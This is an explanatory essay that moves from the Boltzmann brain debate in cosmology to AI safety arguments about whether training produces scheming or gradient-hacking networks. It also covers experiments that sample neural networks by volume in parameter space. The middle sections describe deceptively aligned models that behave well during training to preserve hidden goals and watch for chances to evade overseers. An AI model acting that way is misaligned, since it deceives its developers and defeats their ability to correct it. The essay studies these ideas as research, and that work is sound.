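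In 2004, Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo took Eddington's reasoning to its extreme. If a fluctuation only needs to contain an observer, the most common kind is a lone brain with false memories, surrounded by equilibrium. Norton traces the name "Boltzmann brain" to their work.

Carroll estimates how rare these brains are by assuming that each needs at least 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons. Forming one from the extremely cold radiation in an old, empty universe lowers the entropy by about 10⁶⁶, so brains appear at a rate of about e^(−10⁶⁶), a number so small that the choice of units makes no difference. A region the size of the observable universe that lasts for its present age has only about 10⁹⁶ chances to form one, counting one chance per cubic centimetre per second, so the expected number of Boltzmann brains is practically zero. If the same region lasts for e^(10¹²²) seconds, the expected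 number is also about e^(10¹²²), compared with Carroll's upper limit of 10¹²⁴ ordinary observers.

### Why a universe full of Boltzmann brains is a problem

The standard model of cosmology may describe a universe of the second kind. If the energy of empty space stays constant, an expanding universe keeps a tiny temperature forever and might go on fluctuating. Physicists could therefore use Boltzmann brains to rule out cosmological models, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) also points out.

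The usual argument against our living in such a universe is that almost all its observers would be Boltzmann brains, and we are not. Carroll thinks this argument is too hasty, partly because it treats us as a random draw from all observers. In an example from James Hartle and Mark Srednicki, there is a 50% chance that Jupiter has a trillion intelligent inhabitants. If it did, nearly all observers in the solar system would live there, so by this reasoning the fact that we are human would reduce the chance to less than 1% without anyone looking at Jupiter. We also can't be certain that we aren't fluctuations ourselves, because in a universe dominated by fluctuations, most observers with exactly our memories and surroundings would have formed by chance.

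Carroll objects that such theories are "cognitively unstable". Experiments are our reason for believing the physics that predicts Boltzmann brains, but if we are probably fluctuations, our memories of those experiments are probably false. So if we accept the theory, we no longer have good reason to accept it. He would give any such theory a prior probability of zero or very close to it.

Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, finds it disturbing to need a special principle to reject theories in which most brains are Boltzmann brains, and argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough. What Norton calls "batty brains" suggest one way that evidence could count against these theories. A brain that forms by chance could remember any pattern of days on which the sun did or did not rise last year. There are 2³⁶⁵ such patterns, and the sun rises every day in only one of them.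 Yudkowsky, in *A relatively brief explanation of Boltzmann Brains*, similarly treats the order in our present experience as overwhelming evidence against these theories. Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, sees a difficulty on both sides, because confidence that one is not a Boltzmann brain also seems unstable.

The physics is uncertain too. Carroll and two colleagues have argued that empty space would settle into a quantum state that never changes, in which case no brains would form. Norton doubts that theorems about gas in a box apply to brains. Ćirković, by contrast, argues in *The Thermodynamical Arrow of Time* that the conventional objections to Boltzmann and Schütz are weaker than people assume.

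### From possible brains to possible agents

At the start of *Against Boltzmann mesaoptimizers*, porby is effectively certain that SGD can produce mesa-optimisers in a weak sense, such as a component that learns to do least-squares optimisation. porby is also fairly sure that some configuration of an extremely large network contains an agent that can influence its own training in a surprising way for at least one step. This is known as gradient hacking, because SGD uses the gradient to change each parameter and the agent would be affecting those changes.

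porby argues that most of the interesting questions lie in the wide gap between the two claims. A Boltzmann brain is a valid state of matter, and there may be a physical path to it, but porby is confident that we won't observe one in the next few years. Likewise, some setting of a network's parameters may produce a gradient-hacking agent, and there may be a path to it from the starting values. Even if both are true, the probability of that outcome could still be negligible.

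porby also draws a practical lesson. People who assumed they were Boltzmann brains would have no reason to make decisions, because they would expect to dissolve in a moment. porby thinks it would be just as unhealthy to write off every training technique that can't rule out a hidden agent. porby had once dropped some ideas for controlling out-of-distribution behaviour because they couldn't withstand an adversary of unlimited strength, and only later noticed that this standard would have eliminated every other line of research as well. The post does add that porby had never seen anyone defend such a standard.

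The lesson about decisions applies only partly to neural networks. A Boltzmann brain can't do anything about being one, but engineers who suspect that a network contains a hidden agent can look for it or change the training. Cognitive instability doesn't apply, because believing that a network contains such an agent gives nobody a reason to distrust their own memory of the evidence.

porby's claim is weaker than the post's title might suggest. porby suspects that gradient-hacking agents are easier to reach than Boltzmann brains by "orders of magnitude of orders of magnitude", and says only that it is unclear whether they can arise by accident in every design that lacks defences against them. Some training set-ups would make them more likely. In porby's example, engineers give a very powerful simulator access to its own workings, let it simulate agents over long periods, train it on the results,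 and then apply reinforcement learning that rewards more than the immediate output.

Replying to a comment, porby said the Boltzmann brain was the first example that came to mind of something conceivable, extremely improbable and very important if true, and that a closer analogy probably exists. Another commenter wanted to extend the argument to anyone who works on AI risk despite massive uncertainty. porby disagreed because for some risks people already have direct evidence, such as how much language models know about biology.

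Nothing in the post depends on parameter volume. The network is "extremely large" only so that it can contain the agent, and the post lists the effect of scale as one of many research questions. Nobody else seems to have published work applying the analogy to network size, so any such application has to be inferred from the physics and from the experiments on networks.

### Does a larger network get more chances?

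In Schütz's hypothesis, size makes an improbable state more likely because a larger universe has more places where it could occur. A larger network differs because a training run ends with only one setting of the parameters, however many there are. If each mechanism keeps roughly the same share of parameter space as the network grows, as each program did in the example of a computer's memory, then a larger space doesn't make an improbable mechanism more likely.

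But the agent might be only a small component of the network, and a larger network has more places where such a component could form by chance. If a component needs 1,000 correct bits and could form in any of a trillion places, the expected number of such components is 10¹² × 2^(−1000), or about 10⁻²⁸⁹. A network a million times larger raises this only to about 10⁻²⁸³. A 30-bit component, by contrast, would already occur about 900 times in the smaller network. Size could therefore matter for very small components, but a large one is very unlikely to form by chance unless the number of places grows exponentially, as the number of chances does in Carroll's long-lived universe.

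### What selection changes

Unlike thermal fluctuations, training doesn't rely on chance alone, because SGD favours parameters that lower the loss. Random parameters would almost never fit 10,000 labels for handwritten digits, yet training routinely finds parameters that do. Someone who judged how likely a network was by random draws alone would have ruled out the useful network along with the dangerous one.

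Carroll considers a similar objection about brains, that complex organs arise through natural selection and not through random fluctuations. He replies that this is true on Earth because the low entropy of the early universe left our biosphere very far from equilibrium. But in a universe that starts in equilibrium, a whole biosphere is much less likely to form by chance than a single brain. A network in training is closer to the biosphere than to the gas, because the loss keeps pushing it in a particular direction.

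A Boltzmann brain's improbability is poor evidence about how unlikely training is to produce a gradient-hacking agent, because the brain has no useful intermediate stages and the agent might have some. If 100 bits must all be right before anything improves, random guessing takes about 10³⁰ attempts. If each correct bit lowers the loss by itself and training keeps it, guessing one bit at a time takes about 200 attempts. Some parts of a gradient-hacking agent, such as the ability to plan or knowledge of how engineers train networks, could lower the loss on ordinary tasks early on. Interfering with training has no such obvious benefit, but it might take few additional bits once the other parts exist.

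The comparison works better among networks that fit the data equally well, because the loss then does little to steer SGD towards one over another. In small networks, Mingard and colleagues found that SGD reached such solutions with probability roughly proportional to their volume. The remaining question is what a typical solution that fits the data looks like, which is much like the question Eddington asked about the universe.

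### Eddington's objection applied to networks

A learner with no bias among the functions that fit its training data would behave like Feynman's fluctuation, with order where we have already looked and disorder everywhere else. Real networks do well on new images of the same kind, just as astronomers find more orderly galaxies when they look at new parts of the sky. In both cases, the extra order is evidence against treating all possibilities as equally likely. Physicists explain the order in the sky by an orderly early universe, and research on parameter volume explains the networks' success by a bias towards simple functions.

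Eddington expected a universe with physicists in it to contain as little further order as possible. By the same argument, a learner biased towards small mechanisms will tend to find one that does little more than fit the training data. It will therefore tend to miss an intended mechanism that does more than the data require, just as a universe where a lone brain is enough would tend not to contain galaxies. For example, the network that learned to tell stars from moons could do so from position in the picture alone, so it never had to learn shape.

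This counts against an elaborate hidden agent whenever a smaller solution fits the data equally well, and it is also a reason to expect shortcuts. But if Hubinger is right that an optimiser is a compressed way of producing many different behaviours, the agent might itself be one of the smaller solutions.

### The smallest and the simplest

Carroll told the online magazine *Plus* that a brain is the "simplest" thing that can fluctuate into existence and still count as conscious, meaning that it requires the smallest departure from equilibrium. In a footnote, porby writes that events like the Big Bang seem simpler than Boltzmann brains, and more probable. But under Carroll's formula, a universe that starts in equilibrium is enormously less likely to fluctuate into the state of our early universe than to produce one brain. The footnote could still be right if probability follows description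 length, because a few physical laws and a smooth cloud of gas may take far fewer bits to describe than the exact arrangement of matter in a brain.

*Boltzmann Brains and Within-model vs. Between-models Probability* shows how much the two ways of counting can differ. It describes two universes that could explain your experiences. The first contains one copy of them. The second has physical laws that take 20 more bits to write down, but it contains 10¹⁰⁰ copies. If every copy counts equally, the odds favour the second universe by about 10⁹⁴ to 1.

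Suppose instead that we weight programs by their length, and that a program has to specify both the laws and which copy is yours. Picking one copy out of 10¹⁰⁰ takes about 332 bits, which reduces the program's weight by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ and cancels the advantage of having so many copies. The first universe is then favoured by 2²⁰, about a million to one. The post leaves open whether this is an improvement, because Occam's razor doesn't normally penalise a theory for predicting many stars. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post use the same reasoning to dismiss Boltzmann brains, arguing that a brain on Earth, close to the orderly beginning of the universe, is easier to locate.

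A string of a million zeros shows why the two counts differ. If a million bits fluctuate independently, like molecules in a gas, all of them are zero with probability 2^(−1,000,000). If a computer instead reads random bits as a program, and a 50-bit program can print the million zeros, the computer prints them with probability at least 2^(−50). A newly initialised network's parameters are independent random numbers, like the fluctuating bits, but its architecture turns them into a function, much as the computer turns a program into its output.

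So neither count can simply replace the other when the candidate is a hidden agent. The agent might have a short program but still need many parameters set precisely in a particular architecture, so random parameters would rarely produce it. Or it might reuse parts that the network has already learned, which would make it much easier to reach than its full description suggests. Carroll could calculate the odds of a Boltzmann brain from its mass and the temperature of its surroundings, but porby had no such formula for gradient-hacking agents. In 2024, the debate turned to whether counting the possible networks can tell us anything about the probability of such agents.

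## 2024: the dispute over counting arguments for scheming

A counting argument is an inference that a trained network probably has some property because most possible networks have it. AI safety writers have mainly applied such arguments to scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. Belrose and Pope argued against this use in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), which began a dispute that was still going on in 2026. Their main target was Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming, which draws on a 2022 talk by Hubinger.

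### Three ways to pass the same training

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the transcript of that talk, Hubinger imagines engineers who keep searching for inputs on which a model fails and training it on them. Eventually the model understands exactly what they want and always does it during training, so they can no longer tell from its behaviour why it complies. He describes three kinds of model that would reach this point, using an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, about people who follow the Bible.

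An "internally aligned" model has the designers' goal as its own, like Jesus Christ, who follows the Bible because he wants what God wants. A "corrigibly aligned" model has the goal of finding out what the designers want and doing it, like Martin Luther, who studies the Bible to find out what it asks because he wants to do whatever that is. A "deceptively aligned" model has some unrelated long-term goal and behaves well so that training won't change that goal, like Blaise Pascal, who would rather do mathematics but follows the Bible to stay out of hell.

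Hubinger then counts the members of each class. There is essentially one Christ, because only one set of values matches God's. There are several Luthers, because there are several ways to point to the Bible. There are a huge number of Pascals, because almost any long-term goal is a reason to behave well until training is over. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* uses the same analogy and concludes that a random model that does well in training is likely to be deceptive, so we should expect SGD to produce a deceptive model unless somebody shows that it favours the other kinds.

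Hubinger treats the count as only a first pass at comparing description lengths. He divides a model into a picture of the world, a procedure for reaching goals and a goal. Internally, corrigibly and deceptively aligned models all need much the same picture and procedure, so they differ only in the goal. The internally aligned model has to contain everything the designers want, and the corrigibly aligned model needs enough detail to identify what they want. The deceptively aligned model can have the simplest possible long-term goal. As the designers' goal gets more complex, the descriptions of the first two models get longer, but the description of the deceptive model doesn't.

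This comparison matters only if training reliably ends at the simplest solution, whatever route it takes. Hubinger leaned slightly towards that view, partly because of Mingard's comparison of SGD with random sampling. He has a separate argument in case the route matters. Early in training, a model has rough stand-ins for the designers' goal, such as a faulty coin detector in a coin game. Correcting the detector takes many steps, each with a smaller benefit than the last. But if the model already understands its own training, and SGD changes "get coins now" into "get coins for ever", the model has a reason to behave perfectly at once. Objections to counting don't affect this argument, because it doesn't rely on counting. It depends on whether SGD can easily turn a short-term goal into a long-term one.

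### A shorter goal, but more reasoning

A schemer has to work out, on top of its task, that its goal is a reason to do the task well. Hubinger accepts that this extra reasoning makes it slower than an honest model, and that a training process that selects for fast algorithms would make scheming less likely. But he doubts that training will keep selecting for speed, because he thinks bigger models do better by using simpler algorithms that need more computation. He cites a double-descent curve for translation models, in which the smallest model that fits the training data does worst on new data. He therefore expects developers to move away from speed and towards simplicity as they scale up, which would weaken the only factor in his analysis that works against scheming.

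The curve is weak evidence for this. Those models differed in the size of their internal representation. A schemer's extra reasoning instead takes more sequential steps, and a narrow network can have as many of those as a wide one. Hubinger also didn't know how large the schemer's advantage was. He said engineers might overcome an advantage of 10 bits, or odds of about a thousand to one, with modest changes, but an advantage of 10,000 bits would require a very different way of training.

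Carlsmith tried to estimate how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. He assumed a network with a trillion parameters that devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty and has learned at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept would then take about a million parameters at most, so a schemer with the simplest possible goal would save at most a millionth of the network's parameters. If the model has already learned the concept and only has to point to it, he estimated the saving at 50 parameters or fewer.

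To estimate the effect of speed, Carlsmith imagines a network of 1,000 layers that can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If a schemer takes ten steps to decide to play along, it uses about 0.1% of the steps available. That share is a thousand times larger than the 0.0001% of parameters it saves by having a simpler goal, so he thinks the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal. A schemer also has to keep checking whether it could get away with misbehaving, which may be hard if its overseers set traps.

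He calls the calculation hazy and doesn't know how it applies to models with memory or repeated processing. It also compares a share of computation with a share of parameters, although nobody knows how strongly training responds to either. Both differences could be too small to matter compared with, say, when the engineers stop training.

The answer depends heavily on whether the saving is measured as a share of the network or in bits. Fifty parameters are a negligible share of a trillion, and a still smaller share of a larger network. Carlsmith allows one parameter per bit, so the same saving is 50 bits. Under the idealised prior, which halves a mechanism's weight for every extra bit, that multiplies the odds by 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, in a network of any size. Carlsmith declines to assume that SGD picks models in proportion to their simplicity in this way. He also points out that the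 schemer's extra reasoning may need parameters of its own, and 50 bits' worth would cancel the advantage.

Carlsmith found none of these arguments very strong. He took most seriously what he calls the "hazy counting argument": there seem to be many ways for training to end in a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to rule them out. He describes this as a move towards agnosticism.

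### The same reasoning applied to overfitting

Carlsmith's report also sets out a stricter version of the counting argument. An honest model needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. So there are "more" schemers among the high-reward models, and, all else being equal, we should expect SGD to select one.

Belrose and Pope apply the same form of argument to overfitting. A network that generalises has to give fairly specific outputs on new inputs, while one that overfits can give almost any outputs. The argument goes that there are therefore "more" networks that overfit, so we should expect SGD to select one. Since networks usually generalise, Belrose and Pope conclude that arguments of this form are unsound.

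Their example is an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, who trained a network on 992 problems in adding two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10 to the power of 430 million functions fit the training data. A function picked at random from these has a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each new sum right. By a rough calculation, only about one in 10 to the power of 185 million gets more than half of the new sums right, yet trained networks do generalise to new sums.

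The parody also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can express more functions, most of which generalise badly. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better, and never worse, if engineers adjust the starting weights and learning rates to suit the width. That holds for ordinary test data, but Sagawa's large networks did worse than small ones on the groups where relying on a spurious cue gave the wrong answer.

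Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly, so the counting argument can't be defended by supposing that they can't. They "poisoned" networks by adding a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a second set of examples. The poisoned networks had nearly perfect accuracy on the training data but scored below 53% on a separate test set, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary SGD, without the extra term, reached a solution with 98.5% test accuracy. Many of the poisoned solutions were close to that solution in parameter space.

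Training can reach these bad solutions, but it does so only when the loss favours them. Being nearby doesn't show how much volume they fill. They also fail on ordinary test data, whereas a schemer would do well on it. The parody is a good reason to reject the form of the strict counting argument, but it leaves open whether SGD's actual biases favour schemers.

Carlsmith made a similar point in reply, using the example of a man called Bob who is choosing a restaurant. If a city has many more Chinese restaurants than Mexican ones, and we know nothing about Bob, we can reasonably expect him to choose a Chinese one. If we then learn that he sought out Mexican food in another city, we should change our minds, because that is evidence about his taste. Likewise, someone who knew nothing about machine learning could reasonably have given overfitting a high probability. The success of neural networks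 since then is evidence about SGD's biases. That evidence counts against schemers only if the bias that avoids overfitting also avoids scheming, and the parody doesn't establish that.

### Equal chances for what?

Belrose and Pope think both counting arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give all outcomes the same probability if we know no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for dice because people make them to land on each face equally often. Even for a die, it fails if we count orientations instead of faces, since a die can point in any direction while it falls but almost never comes to rest on a corner. And if we divide the outcomes into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the rule gives any event a 50% chance.

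*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, makes the point with Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and the probability that a random straight line across the circle is longer than a side of the triangle. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the line's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if we pick a random point on a random radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. The question has no answer until we know how the line is chosen. According to the post, counting arguments still give some evidence, but the evidence is weaker the further the count is from the way engineers actually train networks.

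A commenter objected that almost any reasonable way of counting gives friendly goals a tiny share, unless somebody deliberately builds friendliness into it. The author replied with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishing fraction would give it legs, yet it isn't hard to set up a selection process that keeps producing animals with legs. Using invented figures, the commenter put the chance of a friendly superintelligence at 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ for random parameters, about 20% after training on text and perhaps 50% after further training. If training can change the odds that much, the initial count has very little effect on the final figure, and the commenter agreed that the outcome depends almost entirely on the details of training.

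Belrose and Pope consider defending the counting argument with the philosopher Michael Huemer's suggestion that we apply the principle of indifference only to the facts that explain the others. If a network had a "goal slot" separate from the machinery that pursues the goal, its goal would explain its behaviour. We could then treat all goals as equally likely without treating all behaviours as equally likely, and the overfitting parody would no longer apply.

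They reply that networks probably won't have such a slot. Keeping goals separate is inefficient, because the machinery then has to retain information that might be useful for any goal. They prefer to treat a goal as a summary of how a system behaves. In their example, a hospital's planning system asks a language model for many possible treatment plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to cause a lawsuit. More search would lead it to plans that exploit the classifier's weaknesses, such as endlessly cleaning the operating theatre and never operating, rather than to blackmailing the hospital's managers. Belrose later called this part of the essay "an argument in the alternative", meaning that it matters only to readers who still accept some form of indifference.

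Commenters answered that people do pursue coherent goals, and sometimes scheme, whatever their brains are made of. The question about intended behaviour also doesn't depend on whether the network has a goal slot. For example, one can ask whether a network will go to the coin or go right in a new level without deciding whether it has goals. Belrose and Pope themselves list it as an open question which patterns in the training data will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

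### Counting settings instead of functions

Hubinger replied that the overfitting parody counts the wrong things. He used the example of data points on a straight line. By the parody's reasoning, a learner should memorise the points, because there is only one way to learn the line but there are endless ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. Hubinger rejected the claim that there is only one way to learn the line, because many programs compute it and one can add any number of comments or useless bits to the shortest of them. He agreed that counting functions doesn't work and said that his own arguments had always been about parameter settings.

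Another commenter gave a worked example. Suppose a network has one megabyte of memory, or 8 million bits, and works like a computer program. It could store the training data in a lookup table that fills half a megabyte, which leaves 4 million bits free. Or it could use an algorithm of one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, which leaves 7,992,000 bits free. If the spare bits beside the lookup table determine its answers on new inputs, the two ways of counting give opposite results:

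| What one counts | Lookup table | Short algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Different functions | Up to 2^4,000,000 | 1 |
| Settings of the memory | 2^4,000,000 | 2^7,992,000 |

The algorithm has 2^3,992,000 times as many settings, so counting settings predicts good generalisation. Adding memory doesn't change this factor, as in the earlier example of a computer's memory.

Hubinger also returned to his claim that larger networks find simpler solutions, and now explained it by their ability to run slower algorithms. Suppose a small network can run only a fast program of 5,000 bits, while a larger one can also run a slow program of 3,000 bits that fits the same data. The larger network will then almost always use the shorter program, by odds of 2²⁰⁰⁰ to 1. This would explain why larger networks generalise better on ordinary test data. It would also mean that size can change which mechanism a network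 learns, for better or worse depending on whether the slow program is the intended one.

The talk doesn't fit easily with this reply, because if one counts parameter settings, there can't be only one Christ. Swapping two hidden units together with their weights gives a different setting with the same behaviour. Hubinger answered that he had been explaining the argument at a high level. Critics added that nobody understands parameter space well enough to count the schemers in it. Hubinger said he uses the most realistic prior people can reason about, such as one that favours small circuits or fast programs. Using such a prior makes the argument logically sound, but it replaces a simple count with a quantity that nobody has measured for schemers.

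### What the spare bits do on new inputs

In the megabyte example, as its author also pointed out, the free bits only have to make no difference during training. They could be comments that never do anything, or instructions that take effect on kinds of input that never appeared in training, and both would fit the training data equally well. A program could therefore follow the sensible algorithm on training inputs and do something arbitrary on all others.

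Such a program has to check whether an input is like those in training. If the check takes b bits, all the programs of this type together have 2^(−b) times as many settings as the plain algorithm. Arbitrary behaviour is therefore a real possibility if the check takes 5 bits, but not if it takes 1,000.

This explains what is wrong with another parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Belrose and Pope argue that if simple goals make schemers likely, overfitting should be likely too, because an overfitting network can output a constant on everything outside its training set, and a constant is very simple. But such a network also needs a way to check whether an input was in its training set. Specifying 992 random addition problems out of 100 million takes roughly 18,000 bits, far more than a rule for addition. The check could be much shorter if the new inputs differed obviously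 from the training inputs, for example by all coming from a later year. Ordinary test data don't differ from training data in this way, so good test results are not evidence about cases where a short check would work.

Some time after GPT-5's release in August 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes applied the same idea to goals in a discussion under the essay. A program that says only "the goal is" is shorter than one that says "the goal is helpfulness". The shorter program reads the random bits that follow as its goal. If every such goal leads the model to scheme and to give the right answers in training, those bits can vary without changing those answers, like comments in code. Byrnes concludes that counting and simplicity are two ways of stating one argument, which does not predict that networks will overfit.

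Suppose that stating the intended goal takes 20 bits and that scheming needs extra machinery. A schemer doesn't need those 20 bits, but it does need the machinery. If the machinery takes 10 bits, the odds are about a thousand to one in favour of a schemer, and if it takes 30 bits, they are about a thousand to one against. The size of the network doesn't appear in the calculation, but it could affect how many bits the machinery takes. A small network would have to acquire long-term planning and knowledge of its own training just to scheme, whereas a highly capable one may already have both because they help with its tasks.

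Byrnes relies on this last point. He accepts that most networks can't plan or deceive, but his question is about powerful AI, which he assumes can do both. He also accepts that deception takes extra computation, though he thinks this might matter very little. He agrees that counting arguments give negligible evidence if there are other reasons to think a model won't scheme at all, as with the agents in CoinRun.

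So the inference from "most functions" to "probably" fails. Many different goals could still lead to the same good behaviour in training, but only in a model that already plans far ahead and understands its situation. To estimate the probability of scheming from this, we would need to know how much complexity the schemer's machinery adds and how many bits it saves on its goal, and nobody has measured either in a real network.

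Belrose and Pope's own estimate, that scheming has a chance of perhaps 0.1% or less of emerging spontaneously, also needs more support, because refuting an argument for scheming doesn't make scheming unlikely. They do offer some direct reasons. One is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to carry out. But a model that writes out its reasoning can take many more steps than a single pass allows. Another is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. But language models routinely change their answers because of one word, such as "not", so this tendency doesn't prevent sharp changes that are useful in training.

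### Good news, bad news or neither

People in this debate hold three different views on whether a preference for simplicity helps produce the intended behaviour. Belrose wrote in another discussion that the simplicity prior seems, if anything, like good news for alignment. By "simple" Belrose meant functions that vary smoothly with their inputs, and said it would be a shock if neural networks' bias had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. Belrose treats whether a model has really taken on a goal as a question about generalisation, meaning whether the model will keep pursuing that goal in new situations.

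How well networks generalise in practice gives this view some support. One reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed to the CoinRun agents, which improved once the coin's position varied in a few training levels. A vast number of strange policies would also have fitted those levels, but they seem more complicated than going to the coin. The reviewer added that language models learn to follow instructions in other languages from examples written in English, but warned that the simplest way to generalise might not be the one we want, and that going well beyond today's systems could still end badly.

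Hubinger takes the opposite view. He told Belrose that essentially all his hope about the biases of neural networks comes from their not following a true simplicity prior. Byrnes gives a reason to worry about such a prior: the simplest goal might be something like "blackness", which would be disastrous in a powerful system. Another participant told the reviewer that, under every reasonable weighting, the unwanted generalisations that fit the data far outweigh the wanted ones. The reviewer asked why that reasoning wouldn't also rule out image classifiers and helpful assistants.

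Carlsmith shows that the pessimistic view has odd consequences. If training selects very strongly for simple goals and "maximise hydrogen" is the simplest, a model trained to collect gold coins should end up with that goal, even though hydrogen never came up in its training. He is sceptical of this. If training makes some goals simpler because they come up so often, it should make the designers' intended goal simpler too. And if SGD keeps simplifying a model's goal, a schemer can't protect its goal by behaving well, so it has less reason to scheme.

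A commenter in a separate discussion took the neutral view that a preference for simple or general solutions has effectively no influence on whether a model moves towards or away from human values. Another participant thought that a more general model may be better at exploiting flaws in the objective its designers gave it, but that a less general one may memorise how to behave in familiar situations and fail in new ones.

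Part of the disagreement is about words, since by "simplicity" Belrose means smoothness and Hubinger means description length. But they could still disagree if they used the same definition. In the earlier example with mechanisms of 25 and 30 bits, the intended one had a probability of 97% if it was the shorter and 3% if it was the longer. For someone who thinks both cases equally likely, the average is 50%, the same as with no preference for simplicity. If larger networks have a stronger preference, scaling up moves the two figures further apart without changing the average. The neutral view is therefore correct for someone who has no idea which behaviour is simpler, but Belrose and Hubinger have opposite opinions on that.

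## 2022–2026: experiments that sample networks at random

The argument about scheming depends partly on what a typical network that fits its training data would do on new inputs. Since 2022, several groups have studied this in small networks, mostly image classifiers, by sampling networks that fit the training data and scoring them on ordinary test data.

### Guess and check

Chiang et al. (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, drew every parameter of a network at random, checked whether the network got all the training examples right, and started again if it didn't. This "guess and check" procedure doesn't favour any of the parameter settings that fit, so each kind of solution turns up in proportion to its volume in parameter space.

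As Scherlis and Belrose recount, Chiang et al. proposed that, among parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. They called this the volume hypothesis. If it is true and SGD's bias matters little, networks found by guess and check should do about as well on test data as networks trained with SGD.

The method is slow. If a network answered yes-or-no questions at random, it would fit 16 examples about once in 65,536 draws and 32 examples about once in 4.3 billion. With ten classes, random answers would match 30 labels about once in 10³⁰ draws. Real networks fit real labels more easily than this, but the number of draws needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples, so the method only works with very small training sets. On such sets, Chiang et al. found that guess and check and other gradient-free methods reached test accuracy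 comparable to SGD's.

### A problem with the starting weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found a flaw in its choice of starting weights. They used each method to produce 2,000 networks with LeNet, a small convolutional design, training on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang et al.'s starting weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, scaled to the size of each layer, SGD averaged 96.3%.

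The original weights were too large. They make the network's outputs large, so once it classifies every training image correctly, the loss is close to zero and the gradients are tiny. SGD then almost stops, even if some images are barely on the right side of the boundary between classes. Guess and check doesn't have this problem, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number rescales the outputs of these networks without changing the predicted class.

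Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check, which already fitted the training data. SGD improved almost all of them. Peleg and Hein conclude that the settings SGD reaches, which generalise very well, occupy only a small part of the volume of settings that fit the training data.

This counts against the strong form of the volume hypothesis, at least for 16 examples. But 82.8% is far better than the 50% expected from guessing, and those networks were found without gradients. The architecture's bias seems to account for much of the improvement over guessing, and SGD then removes almost four fifths of the remaining errors.

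### Wider networks and deeper ones

Chiang et al. had also reported that good solutions take up more of the volume in wider networks. They compared networks with similar values of a "normalised loss", which corrects for the size of the weights. Peleg and Hein argue that this measure isn't comparable across widths, and the trend reversed when they used a different normalisation.

They therefore looked at plain test accuracy. As the networks got wider, the accuracy of guess and check stayed about the same, except for a slight improvement among the narrower LeNets on CIFAR-10 photographs. The probability that a random network fits the training data also stayed the same. This is what we would expect from the example of a computer's memory, where each program keeps its share as the memory grows.

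SGD did improve with width. In wider networks it found solutions with larger margins, meaning the boundary between the classes lay further from the images. So in these experiments the benefit of width came from how SGD moves through parameter space, not from the volume of good solutions.

The narrowest network also did well when Peleg and Hein trained it on 400 examples, so it could represent a good solution, but SGD didn't find one with only a few examples. Peleg and Hein ask whether developers need large networks or a better optimiser could get the same results from small ones.

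Extra layers had the opposite effect. Guess and check always did worse in deeper networks, while SGD did either worse or the same. Random deep networks were also less likely to fit the data at all. Peleg and Hein attribute the worse results to the architecture, but they don't claim that depth hurts with larger training sets, where deep networks often do very well.

### Treating a network as a physical system

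Physicists have methods for measuring volumes that are far too small to find by guessing. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, defined a network's entropy as the logarithm of the volume of parameter space with a given training loss or accuracy and a given test accuracy. Zhang measured this entropy for a small network trained to classify points on a spiral. Among parameter settings with no training errors, the test accuracy that occupied the most volume was very high, and it rose with depth, unlike in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

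Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, applied similar ideas to four tasks, using techniques from molecular simulation. In many of their models, most of the volume at low training loss had test scores at least as good as those of carefully tuned SGD. This result is stronger than the volume hypothesis requires, because the typical solution sometimes beat the one that training found.

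According to the 2026 journal version, this advantage was more pronounced in narrower networks. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, note that in one of the examples the advantage disappeared once the networks were wide enough. Ordinary training may have caught up, which would fit Peleg and Hein's finding that SGD benefits from width. The disappearance doesn't mean that typical wide networks generalised badly.

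### Counting networks by training and test accuracy

Pakman and colleagues suspected that these results conflict because the experiments used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein's comparison of the two methods used at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues used many more. Pakman and colleagues therefore measured volume with 30, 300 and 600 training images, divided equally among ten classes.

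They used networks in which every parameter is either −1 or +1. A network with N parameters then has 2^N possible settings, so volume is measured by counting settings. They write g(A, Q) for the number of settings that get A training images right and have a test accuracy of Q. Adding g(A, Q) over all values of A and Q gives 2^N. The test accuracy of a typical network that fits the training data is the Q at which g is largest when A is at its maximum. The count falls rapidly on either side of this peak, so a network drawn at random from those that fit would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to that Q.

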